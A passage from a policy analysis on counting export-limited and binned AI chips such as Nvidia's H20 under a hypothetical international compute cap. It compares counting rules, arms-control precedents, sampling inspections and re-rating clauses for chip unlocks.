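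An undercount ten times as large probably does more than ten times as much harm, although the model above assumes the harm is proportional. A small error may be negligible next to the other uncertainties, while a large one could change which country is ahead. If harm grew with the square of the error, a 10% chance of an undercount of 850,000 would do ten times as much expected harm as a certain undercount of 85,000.

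A flaw can also affect several products at once. The unlock that Tom's Hardware reported in October covered three generations of gaming cards, so a country with a mixture of limited models is less protected than it might seem. Unlocking is slower when each card needs individual work. A firmware unlock can spread through a data centre in hours, but a method like the one for the CMP 170HX would take months to apply to a large stock, giving inspectors and intelligence agencies time to notice.

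### How overcounting affects buyers and makers

A type rule would most clearly hurt countries that bought weak chips because they couldn't buy strong ones. Chinese companies bought H20s because US law kept the H100 from them. Under a type rule, the United States would be asking China to accept a count based on the capability that US law had denied it. Chinese negotiators seem unlikely to agree to this without something in return.

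They could ask for a higher cap. Suppose a country has a million H20s and a proposed cap of 2 million H100-equivalents. It could add 1.85 million H100s under an as-sold count, but only a million under the type rule. Raising the cap to 2.85 million would let it add 1.85 million under the type rule too.

The type rule keeps some of its benefit even with the higher cap. With an as-sold count and the original cap, the country could in principle own 13.3 million H20s, which, if unlocked, could do the work of 13.3 million H100s. With the type rule and the higher cap, it could never have more than the equivalent of 2.85 million H100s. However, it could scrap its H20s and hold 2.85 million real H100s, which is 850,000 more than the other side first wanted to allow.

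No study seems to have examined how a type rule would affect makers, so the likely effects have to be inferred from their incentives. Makers might, for instance, scrap chips they now salvage. If a cap is tight, a buyer won't want to use a whole H100-equivalent of its allowance on a chip with 60% of an H100's speed, so the maker would have to cut the price, sell the chip to someone outside the agreement or throw it away. Makers clearly value salvage. Nvidia's memory repairs, for example, are partly meant to avoid unnecessary returns. Scrapping would waste money and factory capacity, though the parties to an agreement meant to slow AI development might not see less computing power as a loss. Makers would also scrap fewer chips if gaming cards stayed outside the cap, since many weaker dies could go into those cards.

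Makers would probably also design separate, smaller dies for restricted markets, because a chip with no hidden SMs would have a low maximum. This would cost more than disabling circuits on an existing die. Assuming the design cost $300 million, it would add $300 to the cost of each chip if the maker sold a million of them. That is less than 3% of what Chinese companies agreed to pay for an RTX PRO 5500. If the maker sold only 10,000, the design would add $30,000 to each, and the maker would probably give up on that market.

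This distortion may be desirable, since no one can unlock circuits that don't exist. SALT II likewise rewarded visible differences between bombers. But US export rules currently push makers the other way, because their performance-density test penalises small dies. The US government would have to change that test before Nvidia could freely sell such a chip to China.

A type rule also gives owners no reason to keep their chips limited, just as it gave the Soviet Union no reason to keep single-warhead missiles in silos that already counted as MIRVed. Once an H20 counts as an H100, unlocking it uses no more of the allowance. Unlocking would not break the agreement, but it could raise the chip's actual computing power toward the level already counted.

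### When a foreign maker sets the maximum

The comparison with SALT II has a weakness. The Soviet Union could keep its own missiles from being counted as MIRVed by not testing that type with multiple warheads. A Chinese company that owns H20s has no such control over how its chips are counted, because Nvidia decides what else to sell on the same die.

If the attributed maximum is the rate of the best product, and Nvidia starts selling a version of the GH100 with all 144 SMs active at the H100's clock speed, each H20 would go from 1.00 to 1.09 H100-equivalents. The total for a country with a million H20s would rise by 90,000 H100-equivalents. If the country was already at its cap, it would have to shut down chips to stay within the agreement. A hostile US government could encourage such a launch to force that shutdown.

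Mature designs leave little room for this. The best GB202 product already has 188 of the die's 192 SMs active, so switching on the rest would add about 2%. The risk is greatest early in a design's life. If Nvidia had released the H20 before any other GH100 product, each H20 would have counted as 0.15 H100-equivalents until the H100 went on sale, and then as 1.00. The parties could avoid such jumps by fixing the maximum when a chip enters the count, much as START I recorded agreed warhead numbers for existing missiles in a database.

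Fixing the number would still leave a problem with the evidence. When the Soviet Union tested a missile with MIRVs, it showed that it could put MIRVs on that missile. Nvidia's sales of the H100 show that Nvidia can run a GH100 die at full speed, but not that the owner of an H20 can do so without Nvidia's design files, signing keys and factory equipment. The existence of a stronger product is therefore much weaker evidence than a flight test was, and the case for the type rule needs evidence that owners can unlock their chips.

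SALT II is a closer match when the maker and the owner answer to the same government. If Huawei sold a firmware-capped Ascend chip within China, the Chinese government could order it to sign new firmware, so the cap would offer other countries almost no protection. The US government might be able to do the same with Nvidia. Nvidia appears to have capped the RTX PRO 5500's arithmetic to meet US export rules, yet the case for counting these cards at the maximum is stronger for those that stay in the United States than for those in China, because a government could most easily lift the limits on the US cards.

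## Rebuttable and graded rules compared on one stockpile

A firmware cap that one signed update could lift is a very different limit from a circuit that never worked. Negotiators who don't want to count both the same way could sort chips by the kind of limit, or start every chip at the maximum and let its owner argue the value down. With the as-sold count and the full type rule, which here uses the arithmetic rate of the best product on the same die, that makes four to compare. The two new rules work like this:

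- **Graded rule:** a firmware-capped chip has the maximum, while a chip with a fused limit and a binned part have their as-sold values. If a chip has both fused and firmware limits, it gets the rate it could reach with only the firmware limits removed.
- **Rebuttable rule:** every chip starts at the maximum. If the owner or maker of a variant proves that a limit is permanent, the value falls to the rate the chip could reach with every other limit removed.

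### The stockpile under each rule

An imaginary country owns 1.4 million chips. It has 100,000 H100s and a million H20s. It also has 200,000 firmware-capped cards that run at half the speed of their full version, which equals an H100. The last 100,000 are binned parts with 114 active SMs against the H100's 132, and 114 ÷ 132 = 0.86. (This assumes the H100's clock speed, which the real 114-SM card, the H100 PCIe, doesn't reach.)

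| Chips | Number | Value as sold | As-sold count | Full type rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| H20s | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Firmware-capped cards | 200,000 | 0.50 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Binned parts | 100,000 | 0.86 | 86,000 | 100,000 | 86,000 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | | 436,000 | 1,400,000 | 536,000 |

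The as-sold count and the full type rule differ by 964,000 H100-equivalents. The H20s account for 850,000 of that difference, or 88%, and the binned parts for only 14,000.

The graded total of 536,000 assumes that all the H20's limits are in fuses, which Nvidia has never confirmed. If the limit on its Tensor Cores were in firmware, each H20 would count as about 0.59 and the graded total would rise to 976,000. So the graded rule depends on a fact that only the maker knows, and a wrong guess changes the count by 440,000.

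Under the rebuttable rule, the total depends on what owners can prove. The count starts at 1,400,000, and proof that the H20's limits are permanent lowers it by 850,000, to 550,000. Proof for the binned parts lowers it by another 14,000, to 536,000. The owner of the firmware-capped cards can't prove that software will never lift their limit, so their count stays at 200,000.

If both proofs succeed, the rebuttable rule gives the same total as the graded rule. Without proof, the H20 stays at 0.15 under the graded rule and at 1.00 under the rebuttable rule, so the rebuttable rule gives the owner a higher total if the maker keeps the information needed for proof secret.

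### Recounts after an unlock

Suppose someone publishes a firmware unlock that works on all 200,000 capped cards. Later, someone finds a way to restore the H20s, either completely or by lifting only the limit on their Tensor Cores. Complete restoration is hypothetical, and nobody has publicly done either. The table compares the chips' resulting capability with three of the counts, treating the H20's limits as fused.

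| What owners can unlock | Real capability | As-sold count | Graded rule | Full type rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 436,000 | Exact | 100,000 too high | 964,000 too high |
| Capped cards | 536,000 | 100,000 too low | Exact | 864,000 too high |
| Capped cards, and H20s to 0.59 | 976,000 | 540,000 too low | 440,000 too low | 424,000 too high |
| Capped cards, and H20s to 1.00 | 1,386,000 | 950,000 too low | 850,000 too low | 14,000 too high |

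The graded rule works well against the kind of unlock that has happened most often. It uses up 100,000 H100-equivalents of the country's allowance while the cap holds, and the count is exactly right once the cap is removed. If the H20s are restored, the rule does almost as badly as the as-sold count.

The full type rule is badly wrong in every row except the last. Accepting that error is worthwhile only if negotiators put the chance of a full H20 restoration above the break-even probability, which is 10% if an undercount does nine times as much harm as an equal overcount.

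Under the rebuttable rule, the errors depend on what the parties accept as proof. If they rejected the case for the H20, the count would match the full type rule to within 14,000. If they accepted it and someone later restored the chips, the count would be 850,000 too low.

### Trainer aircraft that counted as combat aircraft

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, contained a rebuttable rule. The treaty limited the number of combat aircraft, and some training aircraft were also able to carry weapons. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*, seven models of these trainers counted as combat aircraft until their owner certified them as unarmed.

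At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, the owner had to send the other parties a diagram of its weapon systems, a list of the components it would remove, and photographs of each component's position before and after removal. The owner then had to remove the weapon mounts, aiming equipment, firing controls and wiring, or cut sections out of the wiring where removing it wasn't practicable. The other parties could inspect the certification. If any of them reported an ambiguity within 30 days, the aircraft stayed in the count until the parties had resolved it.

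A trainer that had never had these components needed only the certificate, but the owner still had to supply the same documents for an armed version of the type. A smaller die with no hidden SMs could get similar treatment. The treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes a related procedure for helicopters. A country could certify individual multipurpose attack helicopters and then move them into a category the treaty did not limit.

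The protocol also limited the error a bad certificate could cause, because no country could take more than 550 trainers out of the count. START I similarly restricted how many warheads a party could subtract. An AI agreement could let the country claim the lower value for at most 500,000 of its million H20s. Those would count as 75,000 and the rest as 500,000. With the binned parts at their as-sold value, the total would be 961,000. If the H20s were later restored, they would make the count 425,000 too low, instead of 850,000 without the cap.

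Following a procedure doesn't always convince the other side, though. Under New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, the United States converted 30 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the work consisted of removing a switch and a connection box, mounting a plate, removing cable connectors and capping bundles of wire. Russia complained that the United States could readily reverse these steps. The US Air Force is now ready to do so if the government directs it to, which suggests that the complaint was reasonable. A rival's engineers would probably raise the same objection to a fuse that only stores a setting.

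### Who could prove that a limit is permanent

For the H20, the most useful evidence would be Nvidia's design files, which would show what the chip's fuses do and how Nvidia limited its Tensor Cores.

But China would own the chips, while an American company would hold the files. Under a plain rebuttable rule, the United States could keep a million H20s at 1.00 by letting Nvidia refuse to cooperate. China would be right to object to this serious flaw. The agreement could instead require each government to make its companies provide the evidence, and lower the value to the as-sold figure if they didn't. That would give the United States a reason to produce the files if it thought the H20 was easy to unlock, and China a reason to ask for them if it thought the opposite.

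The Chinese government could obtain the files for a Huawei chip, but it would also benefit from a low count, so the United States would want to check that the files described the real chips. In either case, the maker would object to handing its designs to foreign inspectors, and the files could help someone find a way around the limit. A small joint laboratory that keeps the files on its premises seems the least bad arrangement.

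Factory records would add the maker's test results for each die, including which SMs had failed and which the maker had switched off for other reasons. Inspectors would need these records for individual chips, because which SMs are active varies from chip to chip. Chen and Patel (2026) measured Nvidia's B200, a newer chip with two dies. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, they explain that even chips that look the same to software can have different physical SMs switched off. On the chip they mapped, one die appeared to have 78 of its 80 SMs active and the other only 70.

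A maker could falsify both files and records, so inspectors would also have to take chips apart. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a realistic trial. The researchers photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which a colleague had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. They also wrongly flagged 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks that carry out logic operations.

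An H20 would be much harder to examine. Its GH100 die uses a far finer process, which Nvidia calls 4N, and the design has 80 billion transistors. If a die had a billion standard cells, the error rate in the Bochum trial would produce about 330,000 false alarms. Inspectors could avoid most of that work by examining only the fuses and the circuits that read them, but they would need the design files to know where to look.

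### What a sample of 300 chips can show

Suppose inspectors draw 300 H20s at random. Using the design files, engineers try to restore each one, then take it apart to check that its fuses match the files. All 300 attempts fail. If a share p of the stock were restorable, the chance of drawing no restorable chip would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. At 95% confidence, therefore, fewer than about 1% of the H20s are restorable by the methods the engineers tried.

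Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the "rule of three": if none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/n. According to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, the exact formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 chips is about 1.5%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 460 chips.

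In a stock of one million H20s, 1% is 10,000 chips, and restoring them all would add 8,500 H100-equivalents. The test would destroy chips worth only 45 H100-equivalents, and it is a fairly strong check against a country that has mixed many easily restorable chips into its stock.

Inspectors, not the owner, must choose which chips to sample, and they need a complete list of the stock to choose from. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would provide much of that list. Each country would have to register the chips in its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. But a sample drawn from a register can't include chips that aren't on it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, also relies on random inspections, and would have the countries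 that make chips track each one through the supply chain so that owners cannot understate their total.

#### Why a method found later escapes the sample

The calculation accounts for differences between chips but not for what people may later learn about their shared design. A flaw found next year could make nearly every H20 restorable, and a larger sample today would not have revealed it.

This can happen abruptly, as it did with the gaming cards. If inspectors had drawn 300 RTX 3090 Tis in September 2026, more than four years after the card went on sale, and tried every published method, all 300 attempts would have failed. By late October, when TechSpot reported on the unlock, most would probably have succeeded.

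*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a similar warning about drug trials. When a trial finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For chips, a year of failed attacks by engineers with the design files would be much better evidence than a week of failed attempts with published tools. It would lower a reasonable estimate of the chance of a future unlock, although nobody could say precisely by how much.

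The comparison with trainer aircraft is weakest here, because the H20's inactive SMs are still on the die and someone might learn how to reactivate them, whereas a removed weapon mount is no longer on the aircraft. A chip's certificate should therefore expire after perhaps two years, and the owner or maker should have to repeat the test with the newest methods.

### What a re-rating clause has to settle

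Even with renewals, an unlock could appear the day after a chip passes. The agreement would need a clause for raising the value of every affected chip, and the parties should write it before they know whose chips it will affect.

#### The trigger

An announcement on the internet should not be enough to trigger a re-rating, since a government could use a false claim to inflate its rival's count. A test by a joint technical body would be better. The body could draw 30 chips from the register and apply the method to them, and a re-rating would follow if the method worked on most of them.

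The clause would have to define "worked", because after the October unlock an RTX 4090's value could double, rise modestly or stay the same, depending on the measure. The parties would also have to decide how much labour and breakage to allow. The US test for dormant encryption has no such threshold, but for chips it makes sense to treat a download differently from two days of work on each card.

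Secret methods are a harder problem. If the United States found a way to unlock H20s, reporting it would raise China's count, but China might also learn the method from the report. The technical body could test the method in private and publish only the new value, but every owner could still infer from it that a method exists.

#### The notice period

A firmware unlock spreads so fast that any delay before the new value takes effect is risky. A slow physical method leaves more time. At 48 hours per chip, 1,000 workbenches could restore 45,000 H20s in 90 days, adding about 38,000 H100-equivalents. A 90-day notice period would be tolerable in that case, especially if inspectors moved into the data centres at once.

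*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a procedure that negotiators could adapt. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the limits on training, cluster size and research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. If re-ratings followed the same procedure, either country could veto the higher value for its own chips and return to the old count on day 31. Making the new value automatic once the technical body's test succeeds would be safer.

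#### Chips that a country already owns

Suppose the imaginary country has a cap of 600,000 and a graded count of 536,000. If someone then shows that H20s can reach the H100's rate, the count rises to 1,386,000, which is 786,000 over the cap.

If the country complies by switching off H20s, it must switch off 786,000. If it has unlocked nothing, its real computing power then falls from 436,000 to about 318,000, a 27% loss caused by a discovery it may have had no part in. It also has a strong reason to unlock its remaining 214,000 H20s, since they already count in full.

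The parties could raise the cap by 850,000 instead, but the country could then replace its H20s with real H100s. A better compromise is an extra allowance that covers only the H20s registered by serial number and shrinks as they are retired. In return, the country would keep them in monitored data centres, where inspectors could look for signs of unlocking. It would also have to prove that retired chips were gone. The draft treaty already provides for this by counting broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction.

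### Values for the three kinds of limited chip

Both the graded and the rebuttable rule count firmware-capped cards at the maximum. This overcounts the stockpile by at most 100,000, and no sample could show that the cap will last. Makers would also have a reason to use fuses instead of firmware, which would make the limits harder to remove.

For export variants with intact but inactive circuits, such as the H20, the rebuttable rule looks better than the graded one. The graded rule would assume that the H20's limits are fused and give it a low value, even though evidence could show whether they are. Under the rebuttable rule, the country's H20s would start at a count of a million. The country could lower that to 150,000, or to 590,000 if it could prove only that the inactive SMs were beyond recovery. It would have to renew the proof and accept a re-rating if the proof failed.

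Binned chips should count at the capability they are sold with, to the extent that their disabled circuits are faulty. US law lets approved designers overcome its foundry presumption with a datasheet, but a datasheet wouldn't be enough here because it doesn't show which circuits are faulty.

#### Binned parts with some sound circuits

The hard case is a chip with both faulty and sound circuits switched off. The GH100's SMs come in eight groups of 18. If a flaw disables one whole group, 126 SMs are left, fewer than the 132 in an H100 SXM. Nvidia could switch off 12 sound SMs and sell the die as a part with 114 active ones. The chip counts as 0.86 of an H100 SXM as sold, but someone who recovered those 12 SMs would have 126 ÷ 132, or 0.95, so neither the as-sold value nor the maximum of 1.00 is right.

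Sampling is more useful here than for the H20, because the number of sound SMs differs from chip to chip and the average over a large stock is stable. Suppose factory records for 300 randomly chosen parts show an average of six sound SMs among the 30 inactive ones. The parts could then reach 120 ÷ 132, or 0.91, on average, so the 100,000 parts would count as 91,000 unless the owner also proved that nobody could reactivate the sound SMs. If the number of sound SMs had a standard deviation of six, the sample would estimate the average to within about 0.7 SMs at 95% confidence. The inspectors would depend on the records, though, because a microscope can show that a fuse has blown but can't reliably show whether the SM behind it works.

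The effort is hardly worthwhile for this stockpile, because the whole dispute over binned parts involves only about 14,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the as-sold total. The parties could reasonably accept the as-sold value. The question matters more when a maker has switched off a large part of the die, as on the RTX PRO 5000, where 82 of the 192 SMs are inactive. Faults are very unlikely to explain that many, so such a card should start at the maximum, like the H20, whatever the maker calls it.
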